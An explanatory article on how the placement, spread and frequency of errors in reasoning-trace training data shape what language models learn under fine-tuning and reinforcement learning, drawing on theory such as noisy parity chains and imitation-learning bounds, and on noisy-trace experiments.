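# How the distribution of errors within reasoning traces shapes what models learn

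## Reasoning traces, step errors and how training copies them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far, and then picks one. Given an arithmetic problem, it can write the answer immediately or first write out steps that lead to it. Those steps are the reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. Many models separate the trace from the rest of the reply with special tags, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Simpler formats label the steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and put "Answer:" before the result.

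Models learn to write reasoning traces partly from example solutions, many of which contain mistakes. These mistakes differ in where they occur in the trace, whether they spread to later steps, whether the trace corrects them, and how often they appear across the examples. Whether these differences affect what a model learns matters to people who build training data and to those who read traces to check on a model.

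### Where training traces come from

People wrote many of the early training traces by hand. GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, is the best-known example. Hand-written solutions are expensive, so developers often train a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one, which is called distillation.

Another source of traces is the model's own attempts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the basic loop. The model attempts every problem, a program keeps the attempts with the right final answer, the developers train the model on those, and the cycle repeats. When the model fails a problem, STaR shows it the right answer, has it write a justification, and trains it on that justification as though it had not seen the answer.

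Developers commonly filter the second and third kinds of trace by final answer, because comparing two numbers takes far less work than reading a derivation. They assume that steps which lead to a right answer are probably better than steps which lead to a wrong one. This is reasonable, but a guess on a five-option multiple-choice question is right a fifth of the time, whatever the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues left the removal of bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) states that the assumption holds in areas like arithmetic but fails in most logical reasoning tasks.

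In mathematics, too, a flawed trace can reach the right answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's solution to a problem that asks how many ways a student can choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The right count is nine, because three programs contain both mathematics courses and six contain exactly one. The model counts the three programs with both, counts the same three again under another description, counts them a third time, and adds 3 + 3 + 3. It never counts the six programs with one mathematics course, but the trace passes the filter because the total is still nine.

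### One problem, six traces

A smaller problem makes the possibilities easier to compare. A shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens, gives away 5 pens, and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much money does it take in?

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 38 | 38 |
| Early propagated error | 4 × 6 = 26 | 26 − 5 = 21 | 21 × 2 = 42 | 42 |
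| Late error | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 36 | 36 |
| Silently repaired error | 4 × 6 = 26 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 38 | 38 |
| Corrected error | 4 × 6 = 26. No, 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 38 | 38 |
| Valid trace, wrong stated answer | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 38 | 19 |

In the last row, every step is correct, but the trace ends by giving the number of pens instead of the amount of money. A filter on the final answer discards that row but keeps the trace with the silently repaired error, even though its first line is false. Such a trace, with a correct answer and at least one invalid step, is called a flawed positive.

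### What supervised fine-tuning copies

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the text of example solutions. Write x for the question and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the example. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following loss small, on average over the training set:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term penalizes low probability on the example's token at position t, given the question and the example's earlier tokens (written y with the subscript "<t"). The penalty does not depend on whether the token is correct. If the example reads "4 × 6 = 26", training raises the probability of "26" after "4 × 6 =", just as it would have done for "24" if the example had contained that instead.

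Because the model conditions on earlier tokens, it learns each step in the context that the example supplies, including any mistakes. If an example contains the error "4 × 6 = 26" and continues "26 − 5 = 21", the subtraction is correct, but the model also learns to carry on from a false number. If the example instead continues "No, 4 × 6 = 24", the model learns that a retraction can follow a false number. This gives some reason to expect the arrangement of errors to matter as well as their quantity, although the formula alone doesn't show how much.

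Developers can exempt chosen tokens from the loss by masking them. Masking multiplies each term of the sum by a number m_t, which is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest. Masked tokens still remain in the context for later tokens. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses training examples made up of a wrong first answer, a critique and a revision. It masks the wrong answer, so the model learns to write the critique and the revision without learning to write the mistake.

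Masking does require knowing which tokens are wrong, and checking the final answer does not show that. When an error spreads, it is also unclear how many tokens to mask. In the second row of the table, one could mask only "26", or "21" and "42" as well. Masking only "26" still trains the model to continue from the false number.

### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the tokens of high-reward attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known public method of this kind. The method rewards correct answers and adherence to the required format, but places no constraint on the reasoning that leads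 to the answer.

Their algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of G attempts, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then gives attempt i an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

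Every token in attempt i receives this same number as its weight. A positive advantage pushes the probabilities of all its tokens up and a negative one pushes them down. (The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model.)

Suppose a group consists of the first four rows of the table. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The false line "4 × 6 = 26" in the silently repaired trace gets a weight of +1, while the true line "4 × 6 = 24" in the trace with the late error gets −1. Across this group, "24" and "26" each occur in one rewarded attempt and one penalised attempt, so the reward doesn't favour either as a first step. Over many groups, the step that more often leads to a right answer should become more likely. This discourages false steps that usually ruin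 the answer much more than false steps that the model regularly repairs.

*DeepSeekMath* also provides a way to compare these methods by the weight each gives to the gradient of a token's log-probability. Plain SFT gives every token in the example a weight of 1. Filtering by answer gives every token in a trace the same weight, either 1 or 0, and outcome-reward GRPO weights every token in an attempt by that attempt's advantage. All three therefore give a wrong step the same weight as a correct step in the same trace. Masking can weight the two differently, as can a variant of GRPO in which a separate reward model scores each step.

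### Kinds of error

An error is early or late according to how much of the trace comes before it. Studies place errors at different positions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, alter a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, while Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, alter either the first equation or the last. In a trace of a hundred steps, an error at the three-quarter mark can affect the 25 steps after it, whereas an error in the last equation can affect only the stated answer.

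Whether an error is local or propagated depends on what follows it. In the table, the line "4 × 6 = 26" is a propagated error in the second row, where the next step starts from 26, but a local error in the fourth row, where the next step starts from 24. Some papers call local errors static noise and propagated errors dynamic noise.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) uses similar terms for single steps, and the two usages are easy to confuse. In that paper, a step has a local error if its inputs are right but its computation is wrong, and a propagation error if its computation is right but an input is wrong. By these definitions, "26" is a local error in both rows, and "21" and "42" are propagation errors. The paper also defines a restoration error, in which a wrong computation produces a right value, such as "26 − 5 = 19". *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) proposes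 a method for finding where a propagated error began, which may be well before the first visibly wrong line.

An error is systematic if the same wrong rule recurs across many traces, so one trace isn't enough to identify it. If a thousand examples all leave out the subtraction, SFT has a consistent pattern to fit. Unrelated slips, such as 26 in one example and 23 in another, produce wrong targets that disagree with one another.

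An error is fatal if nothing repairs it and it makes the final answer wrong; otherwise the trace has recovered. In a finished trace, a reader can check which happened. This is harder to judge when a researcher gives a model a partial trace to continue, called a prefill, because recovery then depends on the model and the evidence available to it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) grades errors by that evidence. If the trace has miscopied a number from the question, the model can still copy the right value from there. If the trace has miscalculated a number, the model has to work it out again. Recovery is hardest when the trace has already repeated a miscalculated number, because the repetition is itself evidence for the wrong value.

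These classes overlap, which can mislead. In a chain of n steps where each step uses the one before, a propagated error at step k makes n − k + 1 values wrong. In the pens example, an error in the first step makes three values wrong, and an error in the last step makes one wrong. An experiment that compares these two traces therefore changes both the position of the error and the number of false training targets. The traces do have the same number of faulty computations, one each, because any later steps are computed correctly from the wrong value (26 − 5 is 21). A cleaner test of position would use local errors at both ends, which keeps the number of false values the same.

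### Four things a study can measure

Answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the model states the right answer. It is by far the easiest measure to compute, and Chandra and colleagues rely on it because they could not check every trace by hand.

Trace validity is whether the written steps form a correct derivation for the problem. Measuring it requires a checker that examines the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses one based on iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which. A valid trace has to define every quantity before using it, compute it from exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, get the arithmetic right, and end on the quantity the question asks for. The checker does not test which operation combines two inputs, so a trace can pass and still arrive at a wrong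 answer. A checker also needs a rule for corrected errors. The fifth row of the table counts as a sound derivation if the checker ignores the retracted line, and as a flawed positive otherwise.

Recovery rate is the share of cases in which a model reaches the right answer after a wrong step. The rate is meaningful only if following the wrong step would have changed the answer, which Yee and colleagues verified by hand. They also separate recoveries in which the model mentions the mistake from those in which it does not. Jia and Mu call the first self-correction and the second silent bypass.

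Faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect what produced the answer, though the word is used in several ways. Yee and colleagues call text faithful if it gives a reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is closer to trace validity. Jia and Mu test whether changing a step changes the answer, and they distinguish this from full faithfulness, which would compare the text with the model's internal computation. A silent repair suggests unfaithfulness under either reading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) argues that the process behind the answer must then have differed from the stated reasoning. A valid trace can still be unfaithful, since a model might recall 38 from memory and write three valid steps leading to it. A model that writes 26, 21 and 42, and does compute each number from the last, has produced an invalid trace that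 is faithful.

Answer accuracy alone does not show whether a model's traces are valid, whether it recovers from errors, or whether its traces are faithful. Accuracy counts right answers with valid traces together with right answers with invalid ones, so a change in the training data can increase the share with invalid traces without changing the total. Ordinary tests also contain no planted mistakes, so a model that seldom makes errors can score the same as one that often makes and corrects them. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to put a wrong step in front of each model and see what it writes next. Faithfulness requires a further test, since even a model that never makes errors may not be using the steps it writes.

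## What theory predicts from the pattern of errors

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. If the model has plenty of examples and enough capacity to fit them, we can predict some effects of errors from this alone.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a training trace should contain a certain digit, but a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces it with probability q. The replacement is the right digit a tenth of the time, so the right digit appears with probability 1 − q + q/10, or 1 − 0.9q. Each of the other nine digits appears with probability q/10. At q = 0.5, the right digit has probability 0.55 and each other digit has probability 0.05. The right digit remains the most likely until q reaches 1, where all ten are equally likely. If the replacement must differ from the original, the right digit has probability 1 − q and each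 other digit has probability q/9, so all ten are equally likely at q = 0.9.

A systematic error behaves differently because it puts all the wrong probability on one token. If the same wrong digit always replaces the correct one, the wrong digit has probability q and the correct digit has 1 − q, so the wrong digit becomes the most likely token once q passes 0.5. This threshold applies within each context that the model can distinguish from others. For example, a model can learn to leave out a subtraction in problems about shops if every trace about shops leaves it out, even if those traces are only 30% of the total.

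These thresholds apply to a model that always writes its most probable token. A model that samples from its probabilities would, at q = 0.5, write a wrong digit 45% of the time. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for traces generated at random. The gap between the learner's distribution over whole traces and the source's is the sum of the gaps at each step, so a learner with an average gap of at most ε/M per step has a gap of at most ε over a trace of M steps. Such a learner reproduces the source's mistakes at close to the source's rate.

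### Reading the trace or going back to the question

The frequencies of single digits don't measure what happens after an error. In the pens problem (4 boxes of 6 pens, 5 given away), the second step begins with the number of pens in the boxes. A model can predict that number by copying it from the first step or by recalculating 4 × 6 from the question. On a clean trace both methods give 24, so the training data does not favour either, though copying is probably easier to learn.

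Copying the first product and recomputing it from the question give different predictions only when the written product is wrong. Let c be the share of traces in which this happens. If the errors are all local, the second step starts from 24 even when the first step gives another value, so recomputing always predicts the second step correctly and copying fails in a share c of the traces. If the errors all propagate, copying is always correct and recomputing fails in a share c. With a mixture, in which a share s of the wrong values carry over, the loss is lowest when the model continues from a visibly wrong value with probability s and returns to the question otherwise. So s determines how often the model learns to use each method after a visible error, while c affects how many examples it learns this from.

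Local errors should therefore train a model to rely less on its trace, and propagated errors should train it to carry mistakes forward. The first model would often reach the right answer after a wrong step, but its written steps would be a poor guide to how it got there. The second model's trace would be more faithful, but a wrong step would more easily lead it to a wrong answer. These predictions are inferred from the SFT loss and are not proved in the literature. Experiments with corrupted digits can test them directly.

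The inference also assumes that the model can recompute the steps. Redoing one multiplication is easy, but at step 40 of a long derivation the model would have to redo 39 steps without writing them down. Where it can't, its best option under local errors is to read the trace and hedge. There is some evidence that models can bypass a trace. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) follows models through training and reports a middle phase in which they have found a shortcut to the answer but do not yet follow the trace. Later in training the traces and answers agree, so a shortcut need not last when the traces are useful. The order also depends on the task. On comparison and sorting problems, accuracy on the intermediate steps rose faster than accuracy on the answers.

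### The noisy parity chain

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In the k-parity problem, a learner sees d input bits and has to predict the parity of k of them, without knowing which k. A natural trace lists the running parity after each of the k bits.

Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, analyse a noisy version. Each step flips its result with probability e, independently of the others, and the next step starts from the flipped result. Two flips cancel, so the final bit is wrong exactly when the number of flips is odd. To find the probability, write −1 for a flip and +1 for no flip. Each step then averages 1 − 2e, and the product over k independent steps averages (1 − 2e)^k. The product is −1 when the number of flips is odd, which gives

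$$P(\text{final bit wrong}) = \frac{1-(1-2e)^k}{2}$$

With e = 0.02 and k = 50, the formula gives about 0.435, so the answer is little better than a coin toss even though each step is right 98% of the time given the one before. When e is much smaller than 1/k, the formula is close to ke, so errors add up at first.

For comparison, suppose the errors in the same set-up are local, meaning that each step still writes a flipped bit with probability e, but the next step starts from the true value.

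| With e = 0.02 and k = 50 | Propagated flips | Local flips |
|---|---|---|
| Final bit wrong | 43.5% | 2% |
| Average number of wrong values among the 50 | 14.6 | 1 |
| Steps that do not follow from the written step before | 2% | 3.9% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern from the other two. A local flip breaks the links to both the step before it and the step after it, whereas a propagated flip breaks only the link to the step before. Propagated errors therefore leave the rule that connects one step to the next slightly easier to see, even though they do far more damage to the answers.

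Joshi and colleagues prove that this rule can still be learned. Comparing two neighbouring values in the noisy trace gives a copy of one input bit that is wrong with probability e, and correlating that copy with each input bit shows which one it is. If every trace takes the bits in the same order and e is a constant below one half, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. This holds even at e = 1/4 and k = d/2, where the final answers are almost pure noise. The best known algorithm for learning from noisy final answers alone takes time that is nearly exponential in d.

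The proof shows that the data still contain the information, but not that fine-tuning will extract it. It uses a purpose-built algorithm, and the transformers that Joshi and colleagues trained saw only noise-free traces. Their main theorems show that, for another class of problems and under standard cryptographic assumptions, traces from two sources can be infeasible to learn from even when every trace is correct and each source alone would be easy.

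### When wrong step labels defeat training

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyze gradient training itself, but for a different parity trace. Its steps form a tree, each combining two earlier values until one remains. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the problem in a single gradient update from correct steps, while gradient training without the steps needs a great many updates. A model therefore can't realistically learn this problem by bypassing the trace.

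In *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025) use the same construction but flip some of the step labels in the training data. For each step, they measure the share of examples in which an odd number of three values (the step's own value and its two inputs) are flipped. When the training inputs are uniformly random, learning succeeds if this share is below one half by a small margin at every step, and fails otherwise. An even number of flips does no harm because the step's value is still consistent with its inputs. A propagated error flips an even number of the three values at every step after the one where it began.

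In this theorem, the arrangement of errors matters much more than their total number. A tree over k bits has k − 1 steps, so flipping half of the labels at one step corrupts 1/(2(k − 1)) of all step labels. For k = 64, corrupting that 0.8% is enough to make training fail. If the flips instead fall independently on all the steps, the theorem's condition for successful training holds at any flip rate that is below one half by the required margin. The low error tolerance that Yin and colleagues stress therefore applies only to errors that concentrate on one step across many traces, which makes them close to systematic errors.

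The theorem describes the limit of very large inputs, where it makes no difference which step the errors fall on. When Yin and colleagues trained small transformers with d = 128 and k = 64, the location did matter. Flipping 40% of the labels at the first two steps gave a high loss, although the theory allows any error rate below half. They note that the inputs would have to be astronomically large for the limit to apply. They say the study's main limitations are that it covers only parity and only one way of dividing it into steps.

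In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) address the broader question of how many examples a learner needs with and without the reasoning steps. They measure the probability that a hypothesis that gets too many answers wrong still matches both the true trace and the true answer on a random input. The lower this probability, the fewer traces it takes to rule out bad hypotheses. Training on the steps never increases the number of examples needed if some hypothesis in the learner's class generates the training traces exactly.

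That guarantee does not hold when traces are noisy. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some hypothesis fits all the answers but no hypothesis fits any of the traces. All hypotheses then have the same number of wrong traces, so choosing the one with the fewest gives no guidance, and the learner would do better to discard the steps and train on answers. The example depends on counting a trace as wrong if any part of it differs. SFT scores each token separately, so a model could still learn from the rest of a trace that contained one unpredictable digit. The example shows that training on steps can be worse than training on answers alone, but it probably overstates how easily this happens in fine-tuning.

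### Compounding error and recovery

The mistakes discussed so far were in the training data, but a model also makes its own. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, studied the consequences of such mistakes before language models wrote reasoning traces. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound, so that the bound on the learner's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a version in which a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert visits can fall short of the expert by up to T²ε over T steps.

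The cause is that the examples contain only situations the expert gets into. After its first mistake, the learner may face a situation that no example covers, and may then err at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if no mistake led to another. Ross and colleagues cite an illustration from earlier work by Kääriäinen that has the same arithmetic as the parity chain. Its formula gives 14.6 expected mistakes for 50 steps at an error rate of 0.02, as in the table above.

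A second theorem explains why recovery helps. Suppose the learner errs at rate ε in the situations it gets into itself, and one wrong action increases the total task loss by at most u if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner's extra loss over T steps is then at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake ruins every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

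Demonstrations of recovery can supply what this theorem requires. A trace that contains "4 × 6 = 26. No, 4 × 6 = 24" covers a situation that clean traces leave out, and it shows how to recover in one extra step. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects such examples systematically. It runs the learner, records what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds these cases to the training data and trains again.

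DAgger trains on the learner's own mistakes, and the theorem depends on that. Mistakes that a developer inserts may differ from the learner's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on inserted errors and their corrections learned to fix inserted errors but not the ones they made themselves. The learner must also be able to recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case access to the expert gives no advantage over plain copying, using problems in which certain states force further errors. Reasoning traces should usually be an easier case, since the question stays in the context and the model can start again from it.

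Later work also weakens the claim that errors must compound with the square of the length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse copying with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. They assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert and that the complexity of the class does not grow with the length of the task, as when the same parameters are used at every step. For a deterministic expert and a total reward of at most R, the shortfall in reward after n demonstrations is then of order R log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This expression does not include the length of the task, so if the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, a longer trace need not mean a larger shortfall.

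Two features of this result limit how well it applies to flawed traces. It measures the learner's shortfall against the expert, who may be wrong, so a learner that perfectly matches a noisy source still has the source's 43.5% error rate. Foster and colleagues also show that if the expert acts at random and every step earns a reward, it is unavoidable in general that the shortfall grows with the square of the length, though a condition similar to recoverability prevents this.

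### Errors that grow, stay level or shrink

How much a wrong step matters also depends on how later steps use it. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) model a trace as a series of sub-questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. They bound the expected error of the final answer by the sum of two terms. The oracle-trajectory risk is the error the model would make on the last sub-question if everything before it were correct. The trajectory-mismatch risk is the difference between the model's answer to that version of the last sub-question and its answer to the version it actually reaches.

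Their example is 7 × 26, worked as 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model that adds perfectly has no oracle-trajectory risk on this problem. But if it starts with 7 × 2 = 16, it gets 160 + 42 = 202, and all of the error is trajectory mismatch. The second step multiplies the initial error of 2 by ten, which makes the final answer wrong by 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large, even for a model whose answers to single questions are all close to the truth, unless the measure of error, the model's answers and the rule that produces the sub-questions are all stable. Here, stable means that small changes in input cause only limited changes in output. If all three are stable, the error stays bounded, grows linearly or grows exponentially with the number of steps, depending on an amplification factor that they calculate. The analysis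 assumes that the model writes its tokens deterministically. It also suits numerical error better than right-or-wrong scoring, under which the risk cannot exceed 1 and an answer of 202 is no worse than 183.

Steps can also shrink an error. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model that estimates the weights of a linear regression and refines its estimate at each step by using the original examples again. Each step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix. If pretraining covered enough different tasks, the error falls towards zero or levels off. Below a critical level of task diversity, more steps make the error grow. The steps in this model update a vector rather than write sentences, but every step can return to a source of correct information, which the parity chain lacks.

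### Learning to backtrack

Recovery in a search problem means leaving a dead end. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) compares how SFT and outcome-reward reinforcement learning teach this, using a graph in place of a reasoning problem. The path leads from a starting point to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K pairs of nodes, with L parallel edges between the two nodes of a pair, and ends in a leaf. One leaf is the target. The model begins knowing which edges are available at each point and chooses evenly among them.

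The SFT model trains on shortest paths to the targets, which never enter a wrong branch. The reinforcement-learning model trains on its own walks, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length. After training, the number of steps needed to reach a target is proportional to WK for the reinforcement-learning model and to W·L^K for the SFT model. With three branches (W), ten pairs (K) and five parallel edges (L), WK is 30 and W·L^K is about 29 million.

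SFT and reinforcement learning differ in what they teach a model about returning from a wrong leaf. To return, the model has to cross each pair of nodes in reverse. After each crossing, one edge continues the retreat and L edges lead forward again. The shortest paths contain no retreats, so SFT leaves the model's choice among these edges unchanged, and the model keeps turning forward again. During reinforcement learning, the model visits the dead ends and learns to continue retreating.

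Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the walks of the reinforcement-learning model gives a time proportional to WK. The first model therefore did worse because its training traces contained no dead ends, not because it was trained with supervised learning. This fits the result on recovery in imitation learning.

The set-up makes backtracking unusually important and easy. The model's choices do not depend on which target it has been asked for, so it cannot learn to pick the right branch and can only search. A wrong leaf is also unmistakable, because the walk either stops there or has to turn round. In arithmetic, a false line looks much like a true one, and the graph does not model the step of noticing the error. The theorem therefore concerns what a model does after it knows that an attempt has failed.

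### A spectral theory of missing self-correction

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot, in which models often correct an error in a user's text but leave the same error alone in their own. They describe a model's internal state as a vector that changes from token to token, and multiply together the matrices that describe how a small disturbance at one token affects the state at the next. The product's spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, indicates whether disturbances eventually grow or fade when the product is applied repeatedly. They claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a marker such as "Wait" prompts a correction exactly when its strength κ exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

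The two claims are inconsistent. When ρ is 1 or more, models have the blind spot, but the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker should work. When ρ is below 1, the threshold is positive, but models supposedly have no blind spot to fix. In the proof of the second claim, κ must be below the threshold, but the theorem states the opposite.

The theory assumes that the running sum it relies on passes from token to token. In a standard transformer, that sum passes from layer to layer within one token, and earlier tokens influence later ones through attention. One lemma also states that the spectral radius of a product is at most the product of the spectral radii, which is false in general. For example, the matrices with rows (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (2, 0) both have spectral radius 0, but their product has spectral radius 4.

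The proof also treats a user's error as a written token and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state, but once the model has written its error, that error is a token in the context too. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind-spot rates to within 3.2%, but this match cannot support the theorem because its derivation fails.

They also assume that a model can revise an error it has detected. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that errors in the context still harm a model's reasoning after the model has recognised them. A theory of self-correction would need separate conditions for detecting a wrong step and for no longer relying on it.

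## Experiments on local errors and on errors that spread

In theory, training can average out random local errors, whereas an error that spreads can make most of the later values wrong. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) ran the first controlled comparison of the two kinds of error. A program computed their traces, so they could choose how many digits to make wrong and whether later steps would use the wrong digits.

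### How the program plants errors

The program runs a school method such as column addition and prints each variable when its value changes. For 5 + 6, it prints the two numbers, along with a result and a carry that both start at 0. It then prints one digit from each number, the sum of those digits (written "1 1", with a space) and a new carry of 1. To find a median, it sorts the list and takes the middle number, or the average of the middle two. Traces for multiplication and division give the results of the additions and subtractions involved but leave out the steps, because the full traces would be too long.

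One setting controls the share of traces that contain noise, and another controls how intense the noise is within those traces. The noise can change the steps and the stated answer but never the question. It comes in three forms.

| Noise | What the program does | What later steps use |
|---|---|---|
| Static, by character | Finishes the trace, then changes each digit with a set probability | The true values |
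| Static, by line | Finishes the trace, then deletes each line with a set probability | The true values, some of which no longer appear |
| Dynamic | Changes the digits of each new number with a set probability while it computes the trace | The changed values |

Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 traces and tested it on 1,000 new problems. Trained on clean traces, the model scored 100% on adding numbers of up to ten digits, 90.7% on five-digit multiplication and 97% on finding medians of up to ten numbers. When it was trained only on answers, it scored 97.2%, 39.6% and 30.6% on the same tasks.

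### Local noise in arithmetic traces

The model still learned addition perfectly when static noise changed 70% of the digits in every trace. It failed only when the noise changed 90% of the digits in every trace, and even then it succeeded if some traces were clean. One reason is that addition needs few examples. Training on 1,000 clean traces was enough for perfect accuracy, and a set of 20,000 contains that many even if 95% are noisy. This doesn't explain the result at 70%, where every trace was noisy.

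Training on answers alone was much less robust. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the share of noisy answers rose, although random digits should average out in this case too. Whether errors average out therefore seems to depend on how easily the model can learn the underlying rule, and one column of an addition is easier to learn than a whole ten-digit sum.

Havrilla and Iyer describe the noise as "randomly flipping" digits but don't specify whether a flipped digit can keep its value, so it is unclear whether the failure at 90% noise matches the theoretical threshold. The threshold is exactly 90% if a flipped digit must change and 100% if it can stay the same. In the second case, the right digit still has probability 0.19 at 90% noise, compared with 0.09 for each of the others.

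The failure at 90% fits the first reading better, but in a finer series of tests on addition, accuracy began to collapse at about 75% noise. At that level, the right digit is still at least three times as likely as any other under both readings, so the model failed while the data still contained information about the right digit. A likely reason is that the digits it works from are noisy too. If a flipped digit is always replaced with a different one, two written digits are both right 9% of the time at 70% noise and 1% at 90%.

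A model can avoid this problem by going back to the question, which always contains the right digits. Havrilla and Iyer similarly propose that the model attends to several earlier steps and so depends less on any one of them, but they did not examine the model's internals to check. A model that sampled digits at their training frequencies would get most of them wrong at 70% noise. Since the scores were perfect, the tests must have used the most probable digit at each point, or something close to it.

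Harder tasks tolerated less noise. In median finding, 25% noise had little effect, but heavier noise in every trace reduced accuracy to about 50%. Most mistakes were on lists of even length, where the model had to average two numbers. In a mix of the four arithmetic operations, the model mostly failed on the additions and subtractions within multiplication and division, whose working the traces did not show. Noise did the most damage where a single written step required several unwritten ones.

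Deleting lines had a different effect. Accuracy on addition did not fall until every trace had missing lines. It then dropped to 60% when the program deleted three quarters of the lines, but recovered to 91% when the program deleted all of them, leaving only the answers. In further tests on all the tasks, models trained on traces missing about half their lines did far worse than models trained without traces, probably because each trace skips different lines and the model has no consistent procedure to learn.

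Low rates of local damage also had little effect on a more recent model, Qwen3-4B. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes traces in which each step lists an operation, its input, its output and the remaining tasks. The experimenters damaged 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps by deleting two of these four elements or replacing them with random symbols. The model was about as accurate after fine-tuning on these traces as after fine-tuning on clean ones. This is a mild test, since at least 80% of the steps were intact and the damaged ones kept two elements.

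### Errors that carry forward

In their fine-tuning experiments, Havrilla and Iyer tested dynamic noise only on datasets where every trace contained noise. Intensities above 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero on every task, including addition, and lower intensities also hurt performance. In median finding, a model trained at an intensity above 0.3 could not reliably halve a number or tell when to do so.

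However, as in the parity chain, the same intensity produces very different amounts of error with static and dynamic noise. In a trace of 20 numbers, each computed from the one before, an intensity of 0.1 makes 2 numbers wrong on average if the noise is static, and about 12 if it is dynamic and errors never cancel. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the number of wrong values rather than from how they depend on one another.

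Dynamic noise also changes the shape of the trace, because a wrong number can send the program down a different branch. Some of the resulting traces are much longer. In *Training LLMs with Noisy Algorithmic Chain of Thought*, an earlier summary of this work, Havrilla describes static noise as preserving the form of a trace and dynamic noise as altering both form and content. No condition in the study matches both the number of wrong values and the length of the trace, so the effect of carrying an error forward is not isolated.

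The damage is also greater than the averaging argument implies. Under dynamic noise, each step still follows correctly from the numbers before it unless the program inserts a new error there. At an intensity of 0.5, half of the new numbers are correct in this sense, and the wrong ones are spread over many values. The correct value should therefore remain the most likely one, and a model with enough data should be able to learn the rule.

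The difference could come from noise in numbers that the trace doesn't show. At an intensity of 0.5, a visible result that depends on three such numbers would be right only one time in eight, but Havrilla and Iyer do not specify whether the noise reaches them. The longer and more varied traces may also have made learning harder. Their results show that dynamic noise, as they injected it, is more destructive than static noise, but they are weaker evidence that propagation itself is the cause.

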